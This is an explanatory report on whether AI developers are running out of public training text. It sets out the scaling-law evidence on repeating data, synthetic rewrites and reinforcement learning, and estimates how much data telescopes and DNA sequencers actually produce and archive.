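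Compute gives a rough estimate of how much text closed models train on. At 20 tokens per parameter, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would correspond to about 41 trillion tokens. If xAI used 20 times that ratio, as developers of recent open-weight models have, the figure would be about 180 trillion. Both figures are probably too high, because part of the compute went into reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. The lower figure is less than half of the world's distinct good text, and the higher one is nearly twice that amount. Without the companies' own numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the largest runs have already used most of the good text once.

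### How far does repetition stretch text?

In 2022, most developers trained large language models for a single epoch, and some researchers advised against repeating data at all. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues measured how repeating data affects a model's loss. They trained over 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens, for as many as 1,500 epochs. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained on 44 billion tokens for four epochs had a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size trained on 178 billion different tokens.

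To generalize this, they assumed that a model learns a fixed fraction of the information in a token on each pass, so that every further pass is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before. Adding up the passes gives a geometric series, which they approximated as

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats (epochs minus one), and D′ is the effective data, the number of fresh tokens that would train the model equally well. Fitting the constant R\* to 182 of the training runs gave 15.39, so each repeat is worth about 6% less than the one before.

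Take the 100 trillion tokens of good public text. Four epochs means three repeats, so R/R\* is 0.195, the expression in brackets is 0.177, and

D′ = 100 + 100 × 15.39 × 0.177 ≈ 373 trillion tokens

The model has processed 400 trillion tokens and gained as much as it would have from 373 trillion fresh ones. With 40 epochs, R is 39, the expression in brackets is 0.921, and D′ is about 1,520 trillion. The model has then processed 4,000 trillion tokens, worth 38% as much as fresh ones. The fourth epoch adds 85% as much as an epoch of fresh text, and the fortieth adds only 8%. However many times the text is repeated, D′ can't exceed 1,640 trillion.

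Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of the stock already includes a 3- to 5-fold gain from repetition, which takes about three to six epochs by this formula. Going from 4 epochs to 40 would multiply the effective data by a further 4.1. At 2.4-fold annual growth, that would delay the shortage by 1.6 years but require processing ten times as many tokens.

Even that is optimistic. In some of the experiments, loss fell at first and then rose as the model began to memorize its training text, a problem called overfitting. The formula can't represent this rise because it treats useless repeats as harmless. Muennighoff and colleagues also fitted it without the runs they identified as harmed by too much training or too large a model. They report that it badly underestimates the loss of models that failed in this way, including some trained for 44 epochs.

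Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, modelled the harm directly. The simplest version of their law is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The first three terms are the Chinchilla law, with repeated tokens counted as new. The last term is a penalty for overfitting, where P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and the number of parameters per unique token, so it is highest for large models trained on small datasets. Eventually another epoch raises the penalty by more than it lowers the data term, which makes the model worse.

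This leads to different advice. Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended spending most extra compute on more epochs instead of a larger model. Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and fewer epochs once compute is plentiful, and they tested the two recommendations against each other. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the older law called for 950 million parameters and 7 epochs, while theirs called for 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs. Their choice had a perplexity of 17.7, compared with 19.3 for the older law's. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.)

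The simple version of the new law assumes that the penalty for repeating text depends on the ratio of parameters to unique tokens, so it predicts a smaller penalty for frontier models. The ratio was 4.4 for the 2.2-billion-parameter model, and would be 0.2 for a 20-trillion-parameter model trained on 100 trillion tokens of good text. If the assumption is right, each repeat would harm the larger model far less. The estimate that about four epochs are nearly harmless would then look reasonable, but the experiments give little support for the figure of 40 epochs.

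### Getting more out of a fixed dataset

Developers can also change the training method. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could become with only 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited compute. With the usual method, adding epochs or parameters eventually made the model worse. Even with the number of epochs tuned for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

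Much of the trouble came from a setting called weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training and makes memorizing harder. The best value for the largest models was over 30 times the standard one. With the right setting, loss fell steadily as models grew, towards a projected limit of 3.43, compared with a best loss of 3.75 using the standard method. Kim and colleagues then trained several models separately on the same data and averaged their predictions, a technique called ensembling. They projected that infinitely many infinitely large models would reach a loss of 3.17. The standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match that.

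The directly measured gains are smaller. The best single model was equivalent to having 2.1 times as much data, and an ensemble of five models to having 3.75 times as much. The standard method in the comparison already repeats its data, so these gains are in addition to those from ordinary repetition. At 2.4-fold annual growth, a gain of 3.75 would delay the shortage by a year and a half, and the full 5.17 by just under two years.

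They would also take a great deal of compute. The best single model had seven parameters for every unique token and trained for 8 epochs. Doing the same with 100 trillion unique tokens would require a model of 700 trillion parameters and about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, nearly 70 times as much as the run that would exhaust the text. A developer could get part of the benefit with a smaller model, and the final model need not be so large. Kim and colleagues trained a single model of 300 million parameters on text generated by an ensemble of eight such models, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

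They also tried the approach on an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, which they trained further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. The researchers count this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. But the comparison favors the ensemble, because they had improved its training settings, including the number of examples per training step, while the single model used the original settings.

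Masking offers a smaller gain. Xu and colleagues trained models to predict the next token from both ordinary text and copies of it with random tokens hidden, which makes it harder for the models to rely on memorized details. Adding masking to strong weight decay lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317. This was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique data, enough to cover roughly four months of growth in demand.

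The idea came from diffusion language models, which learn by filling in hidden tokens and had seemed to get much more from repeated data than ordinary models do. Most of that advantage disappeared in a fair comparison, because the earlier results had mostly reflected ordinary models' need for stronger weight decay. With the standard weight decay, a diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and an ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the ordinary model 3.42.

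All these experiments are tiny by frontier standards. Xu and colleagues used at most 400 million unique tokens. Lovelace and colleagues fitted their law to models of up to 1 billion parameters and 6 billion unique tokens. Kim and colleagues found a roughly constant gain up to 1.6 billion tokens, but 100 trillion is more than 60,000 times as many. The methods probably help at larger scales too, since overfitting is a general problem, but how much they help there is unknown.

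### Does data already limit progress?

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) classifies training runs by whether they would gain most from more compute, more data or a larger model. It places modern pretraining somewhere between the extremes of unlimited data and unlimited compute. People who study frontier models disagree about whether the shortage of data or of compute matters more.

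AI researcher Will Depue argues in *A Stargate for Data* (2026) that the field is entering a "data-limited regime". He estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of useful public text and expects developers to run out soon. But his argument is mainly about which subjects the text covers. In his view, models are weaker at accounting, law and many medical tasks than at programming because the web contains much less of the relevant work, and much of that knowledge exists only inside companies or in people's heads. Adding general web text would not fix this. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) calls data "the true limiting factor" and names mathematics, medicine, high-quality code and languages other than English as areas where it is acutely scarce.

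Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years, is also pessimistic about scaling. According to *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026), the panel concluded in November 2026 that new, high-quality data is running short and that compute for frontier models costs too much. It expects further progress to come from better algorithms, smaller models and more time spent reasoning.

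In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI accepts that frontier runs could use up public human text before 2030, but expects enough data of other kinds to keep scaling on trend until then. Images, video and audio might increase the public stock tenfold or more, if training on them improves useful abilities as much as training on text does. Models can also generate training data. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year, although most of that output was presumably never meant for training.

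The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites forecasts that the compute used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030 without reaching hard limits in energy, chips or data, but notes that some experts expect a data bottleneck. Growth of 125-fold from Grok 4 would give about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, slightly more than the run that would exhaust public text. Developers could therefore do little overtraining at that scale unless they found other data or used much of the compute for something besides pretraining.

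AI developers already use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes most of its own training text. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful approaches more likely. This method needs little human-written text. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems to train its reasoning model R1, and that the model generated trillions of tokens while working on them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists a "data wall" as the first bottleneck to AI progress and includes reinforcement learning, simulations and interactions with users among the ways around it.

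The shift also reduces the demand for text, but less than proportionally. The forecast assumes that all training compute goes into pretraining. If developers moved half of it to reinforcement learning, the compute-optimal amount of text would fall by a factor of √2, which would delay exhaustion by about five months. Moving nine tenths would reduce the amount by a factor of √10 and delay exhaustion by 1.3 years. Once the share going to reinforcement learning stopped rising, demand for text would grow as fast as before.

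Models improved quickly in 2026, enough to solve open problems in mathematics, so a shortage of text has not yet stopped progress. The median forecast is that text will run out in 2028. The improvement doesn't show that text is still plentiful, because reinforcement learning works best in mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers. Depue attributes much of the past year's visible progress to carefully collected data and tasks in such fields, and says developers are now running short of tasks hard enough to teach the models anything.

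AI developers' spending suggests that compute is still scarcer than data overall. By Depue's figures, developers pay outside suppliers about $7 billion a year for data. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure alone at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The comparison is imperfect, since much of that compute is used to serve customers and Depue's figure excludes data that developers collect themselves. But if buying data were a cheaper way to improve models, developers would have good reason to spend more on it, and Depue expects their spending on data to pass $100 billion a year by 2030.

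## Why would a text shortage lead developers to scientific data?

Developers who run short of public text can look for other material to train on, and scientific instruments produce some of the largest collections of data in the world. The case for training general models on those collections depends on five claims:

1. Better models need more training data.
2. Public text will not supply enough of it.
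3. Scientific instruments record far more data than people write.
4. Developers can obtain that data and turn it into tokens.
5. Learning from it makes a general model better at other things.

Few researchers doubt that more data helps, although the scaling laws behind this view describe only pretraining. Andy Zou, who studies AI security at Carnegie Mellon University, told Nature in December 2024 that advances might soon come from models reasoning over what they have already learned. Results from reinforcement learning have since partly supported his view, most clearly in mathematics.

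Public text is also widely expected to fall short, but the gap this decade may be modest. Epoch AI concluded in its 2024 scaling study that electricity and chips would probably limit training runs to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of that size needs about 820 trillion tokens, twice the effective stock of public text. With fivefold overtraining, it needs about 1,800 trillion, or four and a half times the stock.

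Measured in bytes, scientific data could fill that gap many times over. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2015 forecast that genomics would produce 2 million to 40 million terabytes a year by 2025, whereas all the text on the indexed web is about 2,000 terabytes. But a model may learn much less from a byte of instrument data than from a byte of text.

People disagree more about whether developers can obtain suitable data. Epoch AI thinks protein sequences and medical records are valuable but too few to add much to the supply of training data. Some of the other proposed data doesn't exist in digital form yet.

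The claim that scientific data would improve a general model is the most disputed and least studied. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Aghajanyan and colleagues, in which training a model on an even mix of text and some other kinds of data improved its performance on both. Epoch AI cites a similar result for speech and text. However, speech is another form of language, so these results are weak evidence that data on DNA or galaxies would help.

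### What Li, Villalobos and LeCun argued

Nature's 2024 feature on the data shortage suggested astronomical and genomic data as a way out and reported that Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, had publicly backed the strategy. Her remarks were less specific. According to an automatic transcript of her interview at a Bloomberg technology summit that May, Coconote's *Dr. Fei-Fei Li's Insights on AI*, she called the worry about running out "a very narrow view". She said that companies could build customized models from data in fields such as journalism and health care, and that many industries had not even entered the digital age. Her examples of unused data were health care, the environment and education, and she did not mention genomics or astronomy.

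Li's point about customized models could be right even if scientific data did not improve general ones. A hospital's records, for example, might produce an excellent medical model without improving a general chatbot. Li's company, World Labs, is pursuing another kind of data. According to a profile published with *Fei-fei Li shares her view on spatial intelligence* (2025), she said in June 2026 that it was building a "large world model", an idea she traces to the way animals evolved to see and move.

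Villalobos's 2024 paper lists training on other kinds of data among three promising ways around the shortage, citing genomics to show how much exists. It concludes that this approach, together with synthetic data and better algorithms, will probably overcome the shortage. But in December he told Nature that he was "not very hopeful" about specialized scientific datasets. He said there seemed to be some transfer between many types of data, but it was unclear how available or useful such datasets would be for language models. He expected more from models that can think by themselves and interact with the real world.

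Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued at a conference in Vancouver in February 2024 that training on language alone will never produce human-level AI. According to Nature, he calculated that a person would need 170,000 years to read the 10 trillion tokens used to train a large language model of the time, but that a four-year-old has already taken in 50 times as much data by looking at things.

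The comparison depends heavily on the unit. At 12 waking hours a day, a four-year-old has been awake for about 63 million seconds. Epoch AI's central guess is that a second of video equals about 22 text tokens after a good encoder compresses it. At that rate, the child has seen the equivalent of 1.4 billion tokens, about 1/7,000 of what the model read. What a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, so its raw volume greatly overstates how much there is to learn. The same caution applies to terabytes of telescope images. A child can also move around, handle objects and hear people name them, so LeCun's argument supports robots and video more directly than scientific archives.

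### Archives and experiments

Scientific data can enter training in two ways. An archive, such as a database of DNA sequences, can serve as pretraining material and is attractive for its size. An experiment can provide feedback. For example, a model might propose a recipe for a new material, which a laboratory then makes and measures. In reinforcement learning, the result can replace a program that checks the model's answer. A single measurement can be very useful here because it tests something the model proposed.

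Periodic Labs, the best-known company working on feedback from experiments, launched publicly in 2025 with $300 million in seed funding. Its founders are Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led a materials team at Google DeepMind. According to Maginative's *Periodic Labs launches with $300M to build an "AI scientist"*, the company's pitch is that models have exhausted the internet's text and code, so they now need the means to generate knowledge themselves.

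Fedus explained the reasoning in a podcast interview, which the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 wrote up in *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026). His main complaint is the quality of published materials science data. Two groups can run the same experiment and get different results. A paper may say only that a material was made, leaving out many choices that affected the outcome. And since researchers rarely publish failures, a model trained on the literature learns almost entirely from successes. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which backs the company, gives an example in *Investing in Periodic Labs*. Published values for formation enthalpy, the heat absorbed or released when a compound forms from its elements, are so noisy that models trained on them predict poorly.

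Periodic combines language models and physics simulations with its own laboratory in Menlo Park, California. In Physics Today's *Ekin Dogus Cubuk runs a startup to accelerate physics R&D using AI*, Cubuk says theory and simulation are not enough in solid-state physics. Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs* attributes the company's timing partly to robots that mix, grind and analyze powders and are now cheap and reliable enough to make new materials in large numbers.

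Each experiment can produce gigabytes of data, according to the company's launch statement, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025). At one gigabyte each, 400,000 experiments would produce as many bytes as the world's 100 trillion tokens of good public text. But Fedus cares less about volume than about recording what each experiment was meant to test, how the scientists carried it out and what happened, including when it failed. His team tried having scientists wear cameras in the laboratory, but the scientists disliked them, so the team settled for voice notes and uploaded notebooks. He says that a set of simulation results from twenty years ago is almost useless by itself, because nobody can tell what its makers intended or whether the result was a success. That is a serious objection to using old archives of experiments, though it applies less to DNA sequences,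 which a model can try to predict without knowing why anyone collected them.

Periodic released its first model, Periodic Neon, in September 2026. It has about a trillion parameters and interprets X-ray diffraction patterns, which reveal how atoms are arranged in a material. It beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Periodic's own benchmark for this task. Periodic used its laboratory data in post-training, the stage that adapts a model after pretraining. The result is evidence that new measurements can teach a specialized skill, but not that they can replace text in pretraining. Fedus's own account of machine learning doesn't suggest that they can, either. He says that such systems become good at whatever their data and tasks teach them, and he credits the success of AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure model, to decades of collected protein structures.

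Other companies are taking related approaches. LabCritics' *Dark Laboratories* cites Periodic and Lila Sciences as a sign that the way people do science may be changing. Jack Hidary, chief executive of SandboxAQ, would rather compute new data than measure it. In *We're running low on data to train AI*, he argues that running thousands of laboratory robots costs too much, and that models built on the equations of physics and chemistry can simulate drugs and materials faster. His company develops such models, so he has a commercial interest in this argument. Fedus also uses simulations, but considers testing their predictions in a real laboratory non-negotiable.

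In autumn 2025, the US Department of Energy announced the Genesis Mission, a national effort to speed up scientific and technological discovery with AI, using federal scientific datasets. AZoM's *SLAC'S Premier Facilities And Record-Setting Datasets Fuel DOE Genesis Mission* (2026) describes the role of the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory, a federal laboratory with large archives and the instruments to make new measurements. Because the mission's goal is discovery, it could succeed without improving a general model's writing or reasoning.

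### Text that models write

Scientific data also competes with other substitutes for human text. The most abundant is synthetic text, which models can produce in any amount. The standard objection to synthetic text is model collapse. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Shumailov and colleagues, which found that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose information about the original human data and produce more uniform, less realistic output. Nature describes an image model that began to draw faces with strange hash markings after being trained partly on generated faces.

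Developers can avoid the conditions that make collapse most severe by keeping human text in the mixture, asking for more varied output, and discarding whatever fails a check. DeepMind trained AlphaGeometry, which solves geometry problems, on 100 million generated examples and no human demonstrations. Ordinary prose is much harder to check because no program can decide whether an essay is good.

A more modest method is to have a model rewrite human documents. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, measured how much rewritten text a developer should use. Their models turned web pages into mathematical explanations, lists of questions and answers, tables or tutorials. They then fitted the law

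L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

R is the share of training tokens that are rewrites, and T is the number of distinct human tokens available. The first two terms come from the Chinchilla law, but its constant E now depends on R because rewritten text differs from the test text. F is a penalty for repeating the human text.

In one set of experiments, human text was plentiful and an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters did the rewriting. The best share of rewrites for general web text rose from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 32% at 10²² FLOP. At the larger budget, a model trained on the 32% mixture had a loss of 0.983 bits per byte of text, compared with 1.061 for one trained only on human text. The model trained on the mixture also did better than the rewriter on 10 of 16 kinds of text, with about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute. Some of the gain probably came from knowledge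 the rewriter had learned from its own training data, which included more code and mathematics.

The other set of experiments is closer to a frontier developer's situation. Roberts and colleagues used only 5 billion tokens of human text, plus a small sample of a stronger model's rewrites to show the rewriter what to do. Each rewriter was the same size as the model trained on its rewrites, and was trained on the same 5 billion tokens. Models trained only on the human text began to get worse after about three epochs. Models trained on a mixture of human text and rewrites reached a lower loss at every size tested, up to 3 billion parameters. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% to 71% as the compute budget grew from 3 epochs' worth to 24.

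So a model can benefit from text rewritten by a model no better than itself, which weakens the collapse objection. But the experiments cover only one round of rewriting, and Roberts and colleagues saw smaller gains with a different collection of web text. They also cite a study in which the gains from synthetic mathematics leveled off near 300 billion tokens. Rewriting can help a model absorb what people have written, but it can't add results from experiments nobody has run.

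Epoch AI considered having a frontier model write the training data for a successor with ten times its training compute. To improve the text, the older model would reason step by step, using ten times the usual compute per token. If it has N parameters, writing D tokens takes 10 × 2ND, or 20ND, operations. A compute-optimal successor has √10 times as many parameters, so training it on those tokens takes 6 × 3.16 × ND, or 19ND. Writing the data would therefore take about as much compute as training on it, doubling the total. With training compute growing fivefold a year, a doubling equals about five months of growth. But when Epoch AI proposed the scheme, no developer had shown that it works for pretraining at the frontier.

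### Images and video

Epoch AI estimated that the internet holds around 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, that is about 440 trillion tokens, which Epoch AI rounds to 400 trillion. The conversion rate is very uncertain. One model from 2024 used 1,024 tokens per image, but a model learns little from extra tokens that mostly describe the same pixels. Audio would add another 50 to 100 trillion tokens.

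The table shows how long images and video could postpone a shortage at 2.4-fold annual growth, if each of their tokens were as useful as a text token.

| Estimate | Images and video (trillion tokens) | Raw stock multiplied by | Years bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 400 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Villalobos and colleagues | 1,650 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| *AI in 2030*, including audio | not given | 10 or more | 2.6 or more |

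Villalobos and colleagues concluded that there are too few images and videos to prevent a shortage. Epoch AI was more optimistic, partly because it asked only whether scaling could continue until 2030. Neither could say how much training on video helps a model reason in words, so images and video have the same weakness as scientific data. But developers also use them because people want models that can read charts, operate a web browser and hold a spoken conversation. In 2024, images already made up 10 to 40% of the training data for models that handle both pictures and text.

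### Paid experts and tasks with answers

Developers spend $7 billion a year on outside data. Mercor, a three-year-old company, is one of their suppliers. Depue reports a rumor that it has $2 billion in revenue and a few million experts under contract.

At $100 an hour and 40 words a minute, the whole $7 billion would buy only about 210 billion tokens of new text a year, equal to 0.2% of the good public text. Developers pay much more per token because they can ask for exactly what their models lack. Depue says that demand has shifted from simple labeling towards expert workflows, environments in which a model can practice, and tests that require unusual knowledge. He argues that a dataset that improves a model by 1% can justify a very high price if it lets the model do all of a job instead of most of it.

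Much of this spending pays for reinforcement-learning tasks, which need a problem and a reliable way to score the answer. Programming had a head start because public code often comes with tests. Mercor's founder Brendan Foody, who interviewed Fedus, observed that most of science has no equivalent. Automated laboratories could provide one, since an experiment can score a proposed material roughly as a test scores a program. But experiments are much slower and more expensive than tests, which limits how many attempts a model can make.

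### What would a developer try first?

The cheapest step is to get more from the text developers already have by repeating it a few times, filtering it better and adding rewrites. Because this is all still text, developers have good reason to expect it to help a language model. Next come expert data and tasks with checkable answers, which cost more but address known weaknesses. Developers would add images and video anyway because customers want the abilities models learn from them. When Nature asked OpenAI about its data in 2024, a spokesperson listed public data, partnerships for non-public data, synthetic data and material from human trainers, but did not mention scientific measurements.

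Many scientific archives are free to download, but downloading is a small part of the cost of using data. A model with N parameters uses 6N FLOP to train on any token, whether it comes from a novel or a genome. By Roberts and colleagues' accounting, rewriting text with a model of M parameters uses another 4M FLOP per token. If the rewriter is as large as the model being trained, each rewritten token takes 10N FLOP in total. A token of DNA would then be the better use of compute if the model learned more than 60% as much from it as from a rewritten token.

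In practice the threshold is likely to be higher, because a small rewriter may be enough. Roberts and colleagues cite a study that found little benefit from rewriters larger than about 3 billion parameters. For a model that uses 37 billion parameters per token, as DeepSeek-V3 does, such a rewriter adds only 5% to the compute, so the DNA token would have to be worth about 95% as much as the rewritten one.

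Developers' order of preference could change as they exhaust the better options. A model probably learns less from each further rewrite of the same page, so a developer that had used up its text might accept a source it would have rejected earlier. A developer that wants its model to interpret DNA or X-ray patterns has reason to use such data sooner, because the data trains that skill whether or not it improves the model's English.

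## How much data do telescopes and DNA sequencers produce?

In July 2015, biologists and computer scientists at the University of Illinois and Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory published the forecast that Villalobos and colleagues cite for genomics, the study of complete sets of DNA. They estimated how much data astronomy, genomics, YouTube and Twitter would each produce in 2025, and concluded that genomics would match or exceed the other three in its demands on computers.

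A petabyte is 10¹⁵ bytes, or a thousand terabytes. An exabyte is a thousand petabytes, and a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes. Petabase, exabase and zettabase are the equivalent units for counting bases, the letters of DNA. For comparison, all the text on the indexed web takes up about 2 petabytes.

| Field | Collected per year by 2025 | Stored per year by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 25 zettabytes | 1 exabyte |
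| Genomics | Up to 1 zettabase | 2 to 40 exabytes |
| YouTube | 500 to 900 million hours of video | 1 to 2 exabytes |
| Twitter | Over a billion posts a day | 1 to 17 petabytes |

### Why astronomers keep so little of what they collect

The forecasters expected astronomers to collect 25 zettabytes of data a year and store one exabyte of it, or one byte in every 25,000. Both numbers came from radio astronomy. The Australian Square Kilometre Array Pathfinder, a group of radio dishes, was taking in 7.5 terabytes a second in 2015, and the forecasters projected a hundredfold increase to 750 terabytes a second. That is about 24 zettabytes a year, which they rounded to 25. The exabyte was the expected yearly storage need of the Square Kilometre Array (SKA), a much larger radio telescope then being planned.

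Each antenna in a radio array measures the incoming radio waves millions or billions of times a second, and nearly all of what it records is noise. A special-purpose computer called a correlator multiplies together the signals from each pair of antennas and averages the products over a short period. The noise in one antenna is unrelated to the noise in another, so it averages out towards zero, while a signal from the sky remains because it reaches both antennas. Software then turns the averages into images.

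After that step, astronomers have little use for the original samples and could not afford to keep them anyway. They process the samples close to the antennas and delete them almost immediately, so nobody could have trained a model on the 25 zettabytes. Particle physicists also discard most measurements within moments of making them, which is why the forecasters left particle physics out of the full comparison.

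Biologists find it harder to throw data away. Michael Schatz, who coauthored the forecast, says in Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's announcement of it, *Biggest beast in big data forest?* (2015), that filtering DNA data as it arrives is not entirely practical, mainly because it is hard to decide which sequences nobody will need.

### How genomics reached a zettabase

In 2015, the world had over 2,500 high-throughput sequencing machines, which could read more than 35 petabases a year between them. The amount of sequence produced had been doubling about every seven months. If the doubling time is T months, the figure after ten years is

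35 petabases × 2^(120/T)

The forecasters considered three doubling times. Seven months was the historical trend, twelve was the estimate from Illumina, the largest maker of sequencing machines, and eighteen matched the traditional pace of improvement in computer chips.

| Doubling time | Increase over ten years | Sequencing per year in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 145,000-fold | 5 zettabases |
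| 12 months | 1,024-fold | 36 exabases |
| 18 months | 102-fold | 3.6 exabases |

The slowest and fastest cases differ by a factor of 1,400. The forecasters said genomics would "approach one zettabase" a year if the seven-month trend held, which is a fifth of the calculated figure. But at either of the slower rates, genomics would fall far short of a zettabase.

The forecasters calculated storage separately, from the number of people who might have their genomes sequenced. A human genome has about 3 billion bases, but sequencing machines make mistakes and read DNA in short, overlapping pieces, so laboratories read each position about 30 times. This produces roughly 100 billion bases per person, which take up about 25 gigabytes at four bases per byte. The forecasters expected 100 million to 2 billion people to have been sequenced by 2025. That many people's reads would take up 2.5 to 50 exabytes,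 close to the published range of 2 to 40.

Villalobos and colleagues treat the range of 2 to 40 exabytes as a yearly amount, and so does the table in the forecast. But the forecast's text describes it as the capacity needed by 2025 for human genomes, which sounds like a total for everyone sequenced up to then. The calculation fits a total better.

*Computing Needs for Genome Data are Getting Larger* (Bushey, 2015) relays a report in Nature that some computing experts found the comparison with other fields "not convincing and a little glib", although they agreed that genomics would need enormous computing resources. But Schatz told The Washington Post, as quoted by Keener in *Big Data Problem*, that big data scientists in astronomy and particle physics had thought genomics had a trivial amount of data, but that "we're catching up and probably going to surpass them."

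Growth in the public archives where scientists deposit their sequences already gave reason to doubt the seven-month trend. *The International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration*, a report from those archives, gives a doubling time of 20.6 months for raw data in October 2015 and says it was getting longer. The report covers only deposited data, which was a small part of all sequencing, but deposits would probably have grown faster if the total had been on course for a zettabase.

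### The archives, ten years later

DNA sequencers produce raw reads, short fragments that can then be assembled into a genome. Scientists deposit these reads in three main public archives: the Sequence Read Archive in the United States, the European Nucleotide Archive in Britain, and one in Japan run by the DNA Data Bank of Japan (DDBJ). The three copy one another's public data, so adding their sizes would count most of it more than once.

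The Sequence Read Archive held 3.6 petabases in 2015 and about 50 petabases, in 27.3 million datasets, by December 2023 (Chikhi, Lemane and colleagues, 2025, *Logan*). On January 11, 2025, the European archive held 108 petabases, 67 of them public (Karasikov, Mustafa and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient and accurate search in petabase-scale sequence repositories*). That is roughly 30 times what the Sequence Read Archive held ten years earlier. Doubling every seven months, as forecast, would have produced a more than 100,000-fold increase over the same period.

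Growth has also slowed. Karasikov and colleagues put the European archive's doubling time at about 45 months, or 20% growth a year. In *Growth of Publicly Available Genetic Sequencing Data*, jefftk (2023) added up the bases released each month in the Sequence Read Archive's public records and found a steady 12 petabases a year over the five years to mid-2023. A constant amount adds a smaller percentage each year as the archive gets bigger. Even 20% is far below the 2.4-fold annual growth in the datasets used to train language models. At 20% a year, a developer that used up the archives would have to wait almost four years for the same amount of new data.

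The archives' managers did not expect this slowdown. In *The European Bioinformatics Institute in 2017*, the institute that runs the European archive saw little reason to expect exponential growth to slow. Three years later, *The international nucleotide sequence database collaboration* reported that the shared archives had grown about tenfold in four years, to more than 9 petabytes, and predicted another tenfold increase over the next four. At that rate, the shared archives would have reached 90 petabytes in 2024, and the American archive, including its restricted human genomes, would have reached 160 petabytes. In March 2026, BioData Catalyst's *Release Note* (2026) announced that its research platform gave users access to more than 30 petabytes of Sequence Read Archive data, including data that requires permission. The platform may not offer the whole archive, but its total is far below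 the projected 160 petabytes.

Sizes in bytes are hard to compare because the same reads can take up very different amounts of space. Most files store a quality score beside each base, which estimates how likely the machine is to have misread it. Deleting the scores makes a file much smaller without removing any bases. This may help explain why one count put the American archive at 16 petabytes in 2020 while another put it at 36. *What is the amount of sequencing data produced annually?* (vincenthus, 2023), a forum post, takes the second figure from an Amazon blog, compares it with "3.6 petabytes" in 2015, and calculates growth of 47% a year. But the 2015 figure was in petabases, so the two numbers can't be compared directly.

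The European Bioinformatics Institute has published a more consistent series in bytes. Users deposited over 15 petabytes in 2023, bringing the total to about 105, according to *EMBL’s European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) in 2024*. The next year's report, *EMBL’s European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) in 2025*, gives over 16 petabytes for 2024 and a total of about 123. More than 90% of the total is in two genomics archives, the European Nucleotide Archive and one for restricted-access human data. The yearly deposits are eight times the size of all the text on the indexed web.

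China also has large archives. *The China National GeneBank Sequence Archive (CNSA) 2024 update* reports that the archive had stored more than 16.3 petabytes by 2024.

Even modest data growth strains public budgets. Japan's archive began copying only some of the read files from the American and European archives in October 2023, and in March 2025 it ran short of storage and stopped copying them altogether. It kept listing the datasets but sent users to the other two archives to download the missing ones. DDBJ (2026) announced in February 2026 that copying had resumed.

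Finished sequences take up far less room than raw reads. GenBank, an American database of assembled and annotated sequences, had 60 trillion bases in August 2026, according to NCBI's *GenBank Release 273.0 is Available!* (2026). That is about a thousandth of the 67 petabases of public raw reads, but GenBank is growing faster. *Essential nucleic acid omics* gives 34 trillion bases for 2024 and says that GenBank had been doubling about every two years. Since then, GenBank has grown by a quarter to a third a year.

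### How many people have had their genomes sequenced?

Most DNA data never reaches a public archive, so we can't judge the forecast from the archives alone. In a review of its first 25 years, which ended in 2023, Illumina estimated that scientists had generated more than one exabase (a billion gigabases) and sequenced nearly four million people. The forecast for 2025 was at least 100 million people, so with two years left, the total was about 4% of the low end and 0.2% of the high end.

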